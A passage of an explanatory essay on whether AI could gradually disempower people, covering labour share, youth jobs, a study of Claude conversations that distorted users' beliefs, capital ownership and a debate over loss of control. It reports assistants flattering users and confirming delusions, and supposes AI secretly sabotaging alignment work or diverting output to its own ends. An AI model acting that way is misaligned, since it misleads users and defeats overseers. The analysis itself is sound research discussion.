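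Most of the decline in labour's share of income came before generative AI tools such as ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. The August chart in Phillips's *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (2026) shows the business measure at 66.2% in late 1960 and mostly between 54% and 57% since 2010. According to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026), Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, dates the start of the fall to 2001.

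Economists have attributed the earlier fall to cheaper machines, competition from imports, weaker unions and the growth of very large companies that employ few people for their size. Some of the fall may come from accounting, because statisticians now count firms' spending on software development as investment, which adds to measured output and the income of capital. Dongya Koh, Raül Santaeulàlia-Llopis and Yu Zheng found in 2020 that this change could explain the whole long-run decline in the United States.

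Inflation may explain part of the recent drop in the labour share, which falls whenever firms' prices rise faster than their labour costs per unit of output. Those costs rose by 1.8% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, while consumer prices rose by about 3.7% over roughly the same period. After those increases, a firm that had spent $54 on labour for every $100 of sales would spend about $55 for every $103.70, and its labour share would have fallen to 53% without any automation. Consumer prices also include imports, so the prices that American firms receive may have risen by less.

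If AI were already replacing a great deal of labour, output per hour should be growing unusually fast. It has grown by 2.3% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% in the previous business cycle and 2.2% on average since 1947. In the latest quarter it grew at an annual rate of 4.9%, but a single quarter is a poor guide to the trend. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, argues that the productivity gains so far predate AI (Roytburg, 2026, *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low*).

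Labour's falling share of income means that owners receive a larger part of what the economy produces, whatever the cause. But pay can rise while labour's share falls, so the fall does not show that workers have lost bargaining power.

### Jobs and pay

US unemployment fell from 4.4% in December 2025 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *The Employment Situation*, 2026) to 4.0% in November 2026 (Rainey, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, 2026). The 4.0% rate is slightly above the 3.6% of November 2022, but low by the standards of the past fifty years.

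The November report was weaker than that rate suggests. Employers cut 6,000 jobs when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000, and the labour force had shrunk by a million people in a year. Someone who gives up looking for work no longer counts as unemployed, so a shrinking labour force can hide lost jobs. 59.3% of Americans aged 16 and over had a job, according to Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026), compared with about 60% when ChatGPT appeared.

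AI is only one possible reason. Baby boomers have been retiring for two decades, reducing the share of people in work. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) points to high interest rates and inflation. Rainey quotes the economist Carl Weinberg, who called the report "awesomely strong" because employers were running out of people to hire.

If Weinberg is right, workers should be in a good position to demand higher pay. But average hourly wages rose only 3% over the year, less than prices. A broader measure that includes benefits and bonuses rose 0.7% more than prices in the year to the third quarter. These figures don't look like a collapse in the value of human work, or like scarce workers winning large raises.

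### Young workers in exposed jobs

National figures could hide losses among the people whose work AI does best. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen looked for such losses in records from ADP, the largest American payroll company. They found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, had fallen 13% since late 2022 relative to less exposed occupations. Older workers in the same occupations kept their jobs. The losses were concentrated where people used AI to automate tasks rather than to help with them, and pay hardly changed.

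Two other economists, Seyed Hosseini and Guy Lichtinger, similarly found that American firms that had adopted generative AI employed fewer junior staff than comparable firms, mainly because they hired fewer people. This resembles the first stage of Drago and Laine's "pyramid replacement".

Other research found almost no effect of AI on work. In October 2025, researchers at the Yale Budget Lab and the Brookings Institution compared how the mix of occupations in the United States had changed since ChatGPT's release with how it changed after earlier technologies arrived. The mix was changing slightly faster than in the early years of the internet, but the change had begun before ChatGPT. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 workers in occupations exposed to AI to official records. They ruled out average effects on earnings or hours of more than about 2%.

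These findings can all be true. If workers aged 22 to 25 in highly exposed occupations held 2% of all jobs, a 13% fall in their employment would reduce total employment by about 0.26%, too little to stand out in national data. The Danish surveys mostly covered people already in work, so they might have missed graduates whom firms never hired.

The cause of the American decline remains uncertain. Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and cut back when interest rates rose in 2022, and a tax change that year made software development more expensive. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried to account for these factors by comparing workers within the same firm and by repeating the analysis without technology companies. Their result held, which weakens the other explanations but does not rule them out. Recent graduates were also losing their usual advantage in the job market by the end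 of the 2010s.

All four studies used data that ended by 2025, and AI has become much more capable since. The evidence of harm is fairly strong for young people trying to enter occupations exposed to AI. They already had the least influence of any workers, because they have few other job offers and seldom belong to a union.

### Unions and strikes

About 10% of American employees belong to a union, down from 20% in 1983, but the rate has barely changed since 2022. Factory closures, the growth of services, employers' opposition and laws that weaken union finances contributed to the earlier decline, so AI has had little to do with it so far.

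US strikes have become more common since the 2010s, though from a low level. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, which counts stoppages involving at least 1,000 workers, recorded almost 290 a year in the 1970s, about 15 a year in the 2010s, 33 in 2023 and 31 in 2024. Inflation and a shortage of workers probably explain much of the recent increase.

The number of strikes is a poor measure of bargaining power. Workers may not strike because they can win without striking, or because they expect to lose. The Boston nurses' threat of an indefinite strike, for example, seems to have worked but would not appear in the count. A better measure would compare what unions demanded with what they won and record whether the employer kept operating during the strike, but official strike statistics include neither.

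### Spending and AI investment

Households still buy most of what the American economy produces. Consumer spending was about 68% of output in 2025, close to its level for the past two decades and up from roughly 60% in the 1960s. Part of that rise comes from health care. National accounts count an operation as consumer spending even when the government or an insurer pays for it. The total also doesn't show how spending is divided between rich and poor households.

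Investment in AI has grown much faster. Gondauri and Batiashvili cite $252.3 billion in worldwide corporate AI investment in 2024, but that figure includes money spent buying existing companies, which builds nothing new. Capital spending is more informative. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together spent about $95 billion on buildings and equipment in 2020 and about $400 billion in 2025. Some of that money paid for warehouses and ordinary cloud computing, which were growing before generative AI.

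Even if all $400 billion had gone to AI in the United States, it would have equalled about 1.3% of American output. Companies can outbid households for particular goods, as they have for computer memory, but they are far from replacing households as the economy's main customers. For now, building AI also requires workers. Manufacturers added 13,000 jobs in November 2026, a gain Rainey attributes partly to AI investment.

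### From doing the work to supervising it

In October 2026, EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026) discussed the argument for gradual disempowerment alongside a study of how companies use AI. In *Humans in the Loop*, Armstrong and Shah (2026) describe what a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) group learned from more than 20 companies in health care, retail, finance and manufacturing. The group interviewed executives, managers and employees between 2023 and 2025, according to MIT Sloan, the university's business school.

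Where companies used generative AI, employees increasingly supervised work they had once done themselves. Some customer service staff, for example, went from talking to customers to overseeing a chatbot that talked to them. Armstrong and Shah compare this with the change in machinists' work when computers began to control milling machines.

Supervising a machine can be a strong position or a weak one. People who run nuclear plants and aircraft systems tend to have interesting, well-paid jobs, and they are hard to replace during a strike. Factory workers who watch over automated equipment often earn less. Some of the new jobs were closer to these factory jobs and involved tediously checking what AI had written.

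Some companies also used AI to predict what their experts would say, based on their past work. This saves time, but experts whom colleagues no longer consult have fewer chances to object to a bad plan. The most developed AI projects, however, often depended on support and advice from people who knew the work well, and those people still had influence because the company needed their cooperation.

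The study found no consistent effect on the skills jobs required, and employers chose very different ways to use the same technology. It relied on interviews at large companies that were willing to take part, and Google helped to fund it. It was not designed to measure whether workers gained or lost bargaining power when they became supervisors.

Supervision may also become less effective over time. According to EconoTimes, Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi argue in an August 2026 position paper that people pay less attention when an AI agent repeatedly asks them to approve its actions, and that they may lose the skills they need to check its work.

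### Relying on an AI system's advice

*Who's in Charge?* provides the largest body of direct evidence on whether AI assistants distort people's judgement. It defines a person as situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically her own, or her actions conflict with her values.

Its example is a person deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI assistant might convince her that the forest is only degraded scrubland. It might pressure her into caring less about the forest than she really does. Or it might misstate her opinion in a public comment she asked it to write.

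The researchers analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. One AI model filtered out conversations of little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the rest from "none" to "severe". A transcript rarely shows what a person truly values or does next, so the ratings mostly measure the potential for disempowerment.

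About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. Fewer had severe potential to distort the user's value judgements or actions. Moderate or severe potential for any of these distortions appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software. In some conversations, the assistant confirmed users' beliefs that they were victims of organised stalking. In others, users sent messages the assistant had written and immediately regretted it. Users showed signs of having adopted a distorted belief in 0.048% of conversations, though the researchers could not see harm that users never mentioned.

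Rates this low are sensitive to small errors. The AI ratings were within one level of human ratings more than 95% of the time, but on a four-level scale the system could still have confused "moderate" with "severe". If it wrongly marked one ordinary conversation in 2,000 as severe, those errors alone would produce a rate of 0.05%, about two-thirds of the reported rate. Even at this low rate, by the study's estimate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort reality.

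The researchers looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe cases became more common, especially from about June 2025, but stayed below 10%. A shift towards riskier topics did not fully explain the rise. However, people who rate conversations may differ from other users, and the mix of people giving ratings may have changed over the year. The study does not attribute the trend to any single cause.

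Users gave above-average ratings to conversations that could weaken their judgement, though ratings were lower when people had clearly acted against their own values. If companies train assistants to earn approval, consumer choice could therefore reward this behaviour. The researchers also tested a model that Anthropic uses to score responses in training, and found that it did little to encourage or discourage such behaviour.

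The study covers one product and treats each conversation separately, so it cannot follow a person over months. Two of its four authors worked at Anthropic, and the other two had co-written *Gradual Disempowerment*.

### Why personal reliance is a different problem

By this definition, even a prisoner can be empowered if he understands his situation and acts on his own values. A nurse whose hospital has replaced her with AI could have accurate beliefs and make her own decisions, yet have no employer to bargain with. She would have lost influence over institutions without becoming dependent on an AI assistant.

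Conversely, everyone in a town might follow AI advice about their taxes and travel while the council still depended on their votes and labour. Personal reliance would begin to affect society if many people took advice from the same few assistants about how to vote or whether to strike. Counting risky conversations would not reveal this effect, because each conversation could look harmless.

Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, tries to define the loss mathematically for one person and one AI system that can only give advice. The fraction of the time that she follows the advice is ε, which changes from one round to the next:

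ε(next) = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε)

Here η is how strongly the AI's messages build reliance, and δ is how quickly reliance fades. With η at 0.1 and δ at 0.05, if she follows the advice 20% of the time now, she will follow it 27% of the time in the next round and eventually about 67% of the time.

The index of disempowerment is the value a user could have achieved without the AI, judged by her original goals, minus the value she can expect given her current situation and reliance on the AI. Good advice lowers the index. In one worked example, an AI system rewarded for approval has no incentive to make the user reliant in sessions of 15 rounds but does in sessions of 16, so a safety test that used only short conversations could miss the problem.

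Oberman's index makes the idea precise, but nobody has yet measured it in real life. Researchers would have to know what a person would have done without the advice. The model also leaves out changes in what the person wants, and it has no employers, elections or markets. Adding up the index for everyone in a country would not show whether the government still needed those people.

### The missing political measure

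Political scientists have come closer to measuring influence directly. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared opinion polls with what the American government did about 1,779 proposed policy changes between 1981 and 2002. In 2014 they reported that average citizens' preferences had almost no separate effect once they accounted for the preferences of rich people and organised interest groups. Other researchers replied that middle-income and rich Americans agreed on about 90% of the proposals, so average citizens often got what they wanted anyway.

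Those data end twenty years before ChatGPT was released. Researchers could repeat the exercise every few years to check whether governments that automate more of their work respond less to public opinion. Turnout is easier to count, and in the American presidential elections of 2020 and 2024 it was among the highest in a century. But it doesn't measure how much people's votes achieve.

Of the three channels, only work shows a clear measured decline. The labour share has fallen, and so has young people's employment in occupations exposed to AI, though AI is at most one of several causes. Households' share of total spending has not fallen. There is no adequate measure of the influence of votes, or of the implicit control that Kulveit and colleagues consider most important.

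## Could owning capital replace working?

When labour's share of income falls, the share going to owners of capital rises, so people might keep their economic influence by owning the machines instead of competing with them. Tom Davidson raises this objection to Kulveit and colleagues' paper in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes.

Davidson argues that if wages disappear, all income will come from capital, which people own. They wouldn't need to be good investors, because AI could invest for them. AI systems might earn wages too, but they can be copied quickly, so competition could push those wages down to little more than the cost of running the systems. If AI still earned more, governments could tax its income at over 50% and give the money to people. Davidson also sees no competitive reason for AI systems to own property. Someone who wants the highest return can let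 AI run a business without supervision and still keep the profits.

The objection assumes that AI systems serve their owners. Davidson also accepts that only a small fraction of people would own much. At an annual return of 8%, a nurse who earns $80,000 a year would need $1 million in investments to replace her salary.

### Who owns capital now

Few people own enough capital to replace their wages. The poorer half of American households owned 1.1% of company shares and mutual funds in early 2026, according to the Federal Reserve's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares*. The Federal Reserve's *Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares Held by the Top 1%* shows that the richest 1% owned $28.3 trillion of these assets in the third quarter of 2025. The next 9% owned another $20.9 trillion. Nearly half of the top 1%'s holdings belonged to the richest 0.1%, who held roughly $100 million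 in shares and funds per household.

In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel report that in 2023 the top 1% owned 54% of shares, the next 9% owned 39%, the next 40% owned 6% and the bottom half owned 1%. The top tenth may have owned slightly less than this, because in March 2024 the Federal Reserve corrected an error in the data on shares in its *Distributional Financial Accounts*.

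If the top tenth own about 90%, all these shares and funds are worth about $55 trillion, and households in the poorer half own about $9,000 worth each on average. An 8% return on that would be $720 a year. Many households would get less, since 42% of Americans owned no shares in 2022. The Federal Reserve counts workplace pensions separately, so some workers have a larger stake than these figures suggest.

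Shares make up about half of the $55 trillion owned by the richest 1% of Americans, and a record 33% of the wealth of all American households, according to Axios' *Stocks drive record share of American wealth* (2026). The poorer half of households have about half of their wealth in property, mostly their own homes. Trammell and Patel expect cheap houses to gain little value from automation, because houses aren't used to make computers, robots or energy. Most families also care more about having a home to live in than about its return.

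In 2021, the World Inequality Lab estimated that the poorest half of the world's adults owned about 2% of wealth and the richest tenth owned about three-quarters. Davidson's objection is therefore much more reassuring about humanity as a whole than about most individuals.

### Aristocrats and industrialists

In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, the AI researcher Beren Millidge (2024) doubts that owning capital would let even humanity as a whole keep its position. He points to the landed aristocrats who owned most of Europe's capital and controlled its politics before the Industrial Revolution. They should have been able to buy up the new industries as they appeared, yet within 100 to 200 years they lost their dominance to industrialists who had often started with a small loan and a single factory.

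Millidge's explanation is that the most valuable kind of capital changed. Aristocrats knew what a field would yield and could set the rent to take nearly all of a tenant farmer's surplus, but they knew much less about factories. Suppose a site is worth £100 a year as farmland and £1,000 a year to a mill owner. A landlord who charges £200 doubles the rent but still leaves the mill owner £800 to invest in a second mill. People who own today's companies could similarly misjudge what their assets would be worth to AI-run businesses.

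Small losses of this kind add up. If 1% of the value created in each round of investment goes to newcomers, the original owners' share falls to about 37% after 100 rounds. Faster growth makes the rounds shorter. Millidge thinks people could become much richer during this process, which might take decades or centuries.

When Millidge posted the essay on LessWrong, some readers objected that the heirs of the European nobility are still rich on average. Others answered that this average leaves out the families who lost everything to revolution or land reform.

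When industrialists displaced the aristocrats, one group of people lost its position to another, but no group of owners had ever lost its position to machines. For that to happen now, AI systems would need to own property, or control it so completely that the legal owner no longer mattered. Another reader similarly argued that if AI were fully loyal to its owners, the right comparison would be an Industrial Revolution in which many of the industrialists worked for the aristocrats.

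### Owning a share of everything

An aristocrat who had owned a small part of every new factory, canal and railway would have kept up with the economy. Investors today can come close to this with an index fund, which buys shares in hundreds or thousands of companies. Kulveit, replying to Davidson, cited Millidge's argument that owning a part of everything is hard during a radical change in technology. Index funds buy companies that are already on the stock market, and much of the growth may come from companies that aren't.

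Trammell and Patel report that private companies' share of American corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19%. They attribute this mainly to the growing importance of ideas and software. A secret technology is harder for outsiders to value than a factory, because they have to learn the secret first. Large investors can afford to investigate, so they will pay more for the company than the public would, which gives the company less reason to sell shares on the stock market.

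Davidson replied to Kulveit that AI could invest for people much as venture capital firms do now. But many countries bar people without much wealth or income from most private investments, however good the advice they get. These rules give rich people an advantage over everyone else, but they would presumably apply to AI systems too, so they do little to explain how AI would overtake people.

Trammell has since become more optimistic. On Patel's podcast in June 2026, he said buying a share of the whole market was "already not that hard" and predicted that OpenAI and Anthropic would go public soon. Anthropic did so in November, selling about 1.13 billion shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). The sale was larger than SpaceX's, according to Dina's *Anthropic IPO prices at $83 a share, above range, at about $1.5tn* (2026).

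Small investors can now buy part of a leading AI company, but only after earlier investors and employees received most of the gain from its growth. Private investors had valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May, and *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026) put its value at about $1.5 trillion.

The new shareholders also can't control Anthropic. It has five classes of common stock and sells only one to the public (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Seven people, including its chief executive, Dario Amodei, keep 50.1% of the votes (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*). Even without such rules, a person who owns a millionth of a company has little reason to study how it is run. Millidge expects this problem to grow when AI managers act faster than shareholders can follow. Owning shares could replace a worker's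 income without replacing the influence she had when her employer needed her.

### Who protects the owners?

Owners keep their property only as long as a state enforces their rights to it. Kulveit argues that people in countries such as Britain and the United States forget this because their property has been safe for so long. Davidson replies that property already depends entirely on the state, so automation would change nothing.

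People who lived on capital instead of wages would have more to lose. A nurse whose savings disappear can live on her wages while she rebuilds them. If she lived on her investments and nobody would hire her, she could lose her savings and her income at once. Governments have taken property on a large scale, with little compensation in South Korea's land reform and none in Russia after 1917. Still, shares would probably be safer than a government payment, because a government can cut a benefit in an ordinary budget, while taking people's shares would usually mean changing or breaking its property laws.

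In *Dos Capital*, a commentary on Trammell and Patel's essay, Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that anyone should count on those laws lasting. He argues that AI systems would find it hard to trade if they could not own property, and that if they could, the ones told to seek the highest return would eventually own nearly everything. Davidson would answer the first point by saying that AI systems can trade on behalf of human owners, as employees do today. The second point depends on how many AI systems own property themselves and have no human owner who receives the profits.

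### Why inequality could stop correcting itself

Trammell and Patel ask which people would own the capital, leaving aside the contest between people and AI. They start from the French economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that wealth tends to concentrate because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think Piketty was wrong about the past, because machines have needed workers.

If owners doubled their investment in machines from $100 million to $200 million but there weren't enough workers to run them all, the return might fall from 10% to 4%. The owners' income would fall from $10 million to $8 million, while wages would rise as employers competed for workers. If robots could run the machines, a shortage of workers would no longer limit the owners' gains. The return might fall only to 9%, and the owners would earn $18 million.

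Trammell and Patel expect nearly all income to go to owners of capital after "full automation", though people might still work and even earn high wages. They use the term to mean that machines can produce every good and service, or a close substitute, and that capital is abundant.

The Gini coefficient measures inequality. It is 0 if everyone has the same income or wealth and 1 if one person has all of it. In the United States, it is currently 0.42 for income and 0.75 for wealth. If all income came from capital and everyone owned the same mix of assets, the income figure would rise to about 0.75. The highest ever recorded for a country's income is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Ownership of shares is even more unequal than wealth as a whole, with a coefficient of about 0.9 or higher.

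Inequality would then keep growing if the rich went on saving more and earning higher returns. At present, heirs waste old fortunes and new entrepreneurs overtake them. Trammell and Patel think AI could do the entrepreneurs' work for whoever already had money, and family trusts could stop heirs from spending too much. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* describes a milder version, in which equally good AI advisers earn everyone the same return, so today's inequality persists without getting worse.

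Trammell and Patel's remedy is a tax on capital that rises with wealth. They want it to be global because capital can move between countries. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries, and one of them raises its tax. If the investor earns 5% a year and puts all new investment in the other country, that country will have twice as much of the investor's capital as the first in about a decade. If the return is 100%, this takes less than a year. Capital would also be easier to move because automated factories would depend less on nearby skilled workers.

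In a note added in January 2026, they accept that a consumption tax could even out how much people can spend without discouraging saving. But it would leave ownership concentrated, and they want to spread ownership because it brings power as well as income.

### Would capital keep growing?

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) agrees that AI could raise capital's share of income, perhaps to 70% or 80%. Labour's share would fall to almost nothing only if machines could replace people perfectly in every task or if capital kept growing without limit.

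In the second case, machines would have to keep earning more than they cost to own, however many there were. Albrecht estimates that AI hardware could lose 30% of its value each year, mostly because better hardware replaces it, and that savers want about 3% a year for waiting to spend their money. Returns before depreciation would therefore have to stay above 33% forever. If returns fell below that, owners would stop adding machines and labour would keep some share of income.

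Albrecht also thinks a capital tax would hurt workers. If savers insist on earning 4% after tax, a 20% tax means an investment has to earn 5% before tax. Nobody would build machines that earned between 4% and 5%, so workers would have fewer machines to work with and lower wages. A global tax would stop owners from moving their capital abroad, but they could still save less.

The two sides agree on most of the facts. Both accept that machines and workers have been complements in the past, and Trammell and Patel also cite a depreciation rate of 30% a year for AI chips. They disagree about how productive automated capital would be in the future. A return of 33% is high by today's standards, but a robot factory that could build a copy of itself every year would earn about 100%. It might keep earning that until it ran short of land, energy or materials. Nobody has evidence on how far off those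 limits are.

The rest of the disagreement comes from their assumptions. Trammell and Patel start with full automation, while Albrecht starts with today's economy and asks how it would become fully automated. Albrecht also treats inequality as a split between workers and owners, and so says little about inequality among owners, which could become extreme even if workers kept 20% or 30% of income.

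Albrecht considers how the tax would affect wages but mostly leaves out what the government does with the revenue. Suppose a 20% tax on capital income shrinks the economy by 10%, and all the revenue goes to workers. If workers earned 60 of every 100 units of income before the tax, their wages fall to 54 and they receive 7.2 in payments, so they gain almost nothing. If they earned only 10, their wages fall to 9 but they receive 16.2, so their income more than doubles. In this second case, the tax would leave them better off even if the economy shrank by 40%. Albrecht's warning is therefore most persuasive early in automation, when wages are still a large share of income, and Trammell and Patel's proposal is most persuasive later. Trammell and Patel accept that the tax would slow growth, so the lost output would build up over time.

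### If wealth outside human control grows faster

Millidge and Davidson disagree about whether wealth could pass out of human hands altogether. A simple calculation shows how much depends on growth rates. Suppose people own 90% of all wealth, and it grows by 8% a year after they have paid for what they consume. The other 10% is outside effective human control and grows by 12% a year. After *t* years, people's share is:

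0.9 × 1.08^*t* / (0.9 × 1.08^*t* + 0.1 × 1.12^*t*)

If total wealth starts at 100, the results are:

| Years | People's wealth | Other wealth | People's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| 30 | 906 | 300 | 75% |
| 60 | 9,113 | 8,976 | 50% |
| 100 | 198,000 | 835,000 | 19% |

After 60 years people are about 100 times richer but own only half of everything, which is relative disempowerment.

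The gap could persist only if some wealth were outside human control. Such wealth might belong to AI systems with legal rights, or to companies and trusts that reinvested everything and that nobody could direct. No large pool of it seems to exist today, so the starting figure of 10% is already a strong assumption.

The wealth of AI-run companies would also need a lasting advantage to keep outgrowing people's wealth. The companies might earn higher returns if they had investments that people could not buy, but equally good AI advisers would help people narrow the difference. Even with equal returns, people's wealth could grow more slowly because they spend some of it. If all capital earned 12% a year, and people spent 4% of their wealth each year while the companies spent nothing, people's wealth would grow by 8% a year and the companies' by 12%. People 100 times richer than today could afford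 to spend a smaller fraction, though they might not choose to.

People's share of wealth would keep falling only if governments did nothing about the gap in growth rates. Davidson's 50% tax on AI income would cut the growth of the other wealth from 12% to 6%, and people's share would then rise. An annual tax of about 3.6% on that wealth itself would be enough to stop people's share from falling. A government couldn't impose either tax if it couldn't identify the wealth, or if it depended on the companies that held it.

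Growth would also have to continue. At these rates total wealth would grow about 180-fold in 60 years, and shortages of land or energy could reduce everyone's returns long before then. The gap might shrink as returns fell, but people who kept spending would still fall behind companies that didn't.

The calculation also treats people as a single owner. Suppose a tenth of human wealth belongs to people who reinvest everything and earn 12% a year, while the rest still grows by 8%. People's share is then 53% after 100 years instead of 19%, and it never falls below 47%. But by then, the group that started with a tenth of human wealth owns about four-fifths of it.

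## Would everyone lose control, or only most people?

People as a group could keep nearly all the world's wealth even if most individuals had none. Power concentration means that a few people gain control while most lose it. Kulveit and colleagues warn of a broader loss, in which even presidents and chief executives can no longer direct the AI systems that run their institutions. A nurse with no job or savings might not notice the difference, but if a few people still had control, others could try to persuade or overthrow them, whereas if everyone had lost it, nobody could change course.

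Tom Davidson, whose case for owning capital assumed that AI would serve its owners, doubts that everyone would lose control. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he argues that the most convincing arguments for gradual disempowerment either depend on misaligned AI or end with power concentrated in a few people. He accepts that states would have less reason to serve people whose work they no longer needed. Owners, executives and officials could gain from this without plotting to, because ordinary competition would weaken everyone else. But Davidson sees no good explanation of how those few would then lose control.

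### Davidson's dilemma

If AI systems are badly misaligned and seek power, the danger is the familiar one of an AI takeover. If they instead serve their users faithfully, leaders can ask where their own decisions are heading and get a truthful answer. Davidson thinks a few dozen people control the leading AI companies and the most powerful governments. If advisers warned these people that they were about to lose everything, they would have strong reason to agree on a different course.

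Between these cases, AI might not seek power but still serve people imperfectly, for example by telling managers what they want to hear. Davidson calls this the most distinctive version of gradual disempowerment, but doubts that it would last. Companies could have millions of AI systems research alignment for years, each thinking more than 100 times as fast as a person. If these systems were aligned well enough to make a real effort, each generation would align the next one better. If they secretly sabotaged the work, the problem would again be an AI takeover. Davidson allows for one exception, which is AI that cares only about earning its reward and neither helps nor hinders alignment work.

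Davidson can imagine everyone losing control even if alignment is solved, but guesses that this is about ten times less likely than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. If those had a 20% chance, for example, the chance of everyone losing control despite alignment would be 2%. Davidson made this guess after a couple of days of reading and thinking, and no data support it. One of the paper's co-authors objected that a danger can deserve attention even if it is less likely than the worst ones, and Davidson softened the wording.

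Davidson also tried to build the strongest case for the other side. It starts with about 20 leading AI companies, several rival blocs of countries and hundreds of firms that adapt AI for particular customers. People prefer assistants that flatter them and play down distant dangers, so companies that sell truthful ones lose business. New beliefs make the loss of control seem harmless or even admirable. Eventually, anyone who wants to compete has to use AI systems that divert more than 99% of what they produce to the systems' own purposes. Davidson found this case more convincing than expected, but still thought such a large cultural change unlikely. Cultures often change because older generations die, and Davidson expects people to live much longer. A co-author replied that old people usually lose their influence well before they die, as they stop working and fall out of touch, and that AI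 could do the same to almost everyone.

### Whom would the AI serve?

Kulveit answered that the dispute depends on what "aligned" means. Developers usually mean that a system does what they want and handles conflicts between their wishes tolerably well. Kulveit thinks people could lose control even if every system met that standard. A much more demanding standard requires AI to do what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought longer. Kulveit agrees that such AI would prevent gradual disempowerment, but no company is close to building it.

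Under the ordinary standard, a government's AI would probably serve the government as an institution rather than the people who nominally run it. Kulveit compares this with the British tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, whose predecessors go back to about the thirteenth century. Early kings had much say over customs duties and could spend the money. The agency still collects taxes in the king's name, but he has almost no say in how much it collects or where the money goes.

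The same could happen to an elected president. If the American government's AI served the state in general, officials might end up approving whatever it proposed. If it served the president personally, the country would become a dictatorship, and Kulveit expects citizens and the rest of the government would resist.

Davidson asked why officials would not foresee this and change the AI's instructions, and why an AI that served the state would ignore the state's formal duty to protect its people. Kulveit answered that leaders have less freedom than they seem to. A chief executive who refuses to automate may lose her job to someone who will, so the company chooses its leader as much as she directs it. This is persuasive about individual executives, but companies still pay most of their profits to shareholders or invest them on the shareholders' behalf, so some people continue to benefit. For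 the argument to hold, that would have to stop, and the exchange gave no clear reason why it would.

A reader pointed out that the royal comparison also has a weakness. Charles I fought Parliament and was executed in 1649, James II lost his throne in 1688, and later monarchs gave way partly because they knew what had happened to earlier ones, so this was not a slow change that nobody noticed. The reader thought it looked more like a violent AI takeover, followed by surrender elsewhere, than like gradual disempowerment. The kings also lost power to other people, so their history is better evidence for a change of rulers than for a world without human rulers.

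David Duvenaud, who also co-wrote the paper, prefers the example of the English aristocrats who lost their dominance to industrialists. In a podcast interview with Robert Wiblin, he pointed out that the aristocrats could see what was happening. Truthful advisers would not have helped much if each aristocrat had been unable or unwilling to act on their advice.

### When rivals can agree to slow down

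Suppose two rival states, A and B, decide each year how quickly to hand military planning and administration to AI. Both would rather go slowly, so that officials can check what the systems do, but each fears falling behind the other. The table gives invented values for each outcome, with A's value first.

| | B delegates slowly | B delegates quickly |
|---|---|---|
| A delegates slowly | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
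| A delegates quickly | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If they make this choice only once, each does better by going quickly whatever the other does. Both therefore get 1, although both could have had 3. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A truthful adviser could explain this to both governments and still not change the outcome.

Davidson points out that real states would face the choice again and again, which makes cooperation possible. Each could promise to go slowly as long as the other did, and to go quickly forever if the other cheated. Let δ be the value a government puts on next year's payoff compared with this year's, including the chance that the rivalry continues. Neither gains by cheating if:

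δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5

With δ at 0.8, going slowly forever is worth 15 to each state, while cheating is worth 9. With δ at 0.4, going slowly is worth 5 and cheating about 5.7, so the agreement collapses.

Cheating must also be detected quickly. If B needed two years to discover that A had cheated, A would gain two years of advantage, and δ would have to be at least 0.71. Davidson suggests that discovery might be slow because A's AI would have to inspect the code and training data of B's AI to confirm that it will keep a promise. B would refuse, since the inspector might pass B's secrets to A. And if a single year's lead let A dominate B permanently, B could never punish A for cheating, so A's promise would be worthless.

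Even when both states would gain from an agreement, they have to settle its terms. One of the paper's co-authors noted that there is often no obviously correct way to divide the gains, so negotiations can fail even when nobody wants them to. The same co-author suggested that leaders might knowingly accept a bad bargain, such as a century of wealth and power followed by the loss of everything to their AI. In the example, such a leader has a low δ. This leader would hand over power by choice, so better advice would not prevent it.

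Davidson's objection is therefore strongest when there are few rivals, they can inspect each other, and a brief lead isn't decisive. The Cold War offers some support, since the United States and the Soviet Union signed treaties limiting nuclear weapons despite deep distrust. But they could use satellites to count each other's missile silos, and there is no similar way to check how many decisions a general leaves to software.

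People might also stay in charge under competition, even without an agreement to keep them there. Suppose one company tells its AI to become as powerful as possible, and another gives its AI the same goal but requires that its human managers stay in control. A defender of the paper predicted that the first company would win because its AI would never have to wait for people to make decisions. A critic replied that the second company's AI could compete just as hard if people decided only how to use what it gained. Keeping people alive would cost little, since feeding everyone takes around 1% of the world's output.

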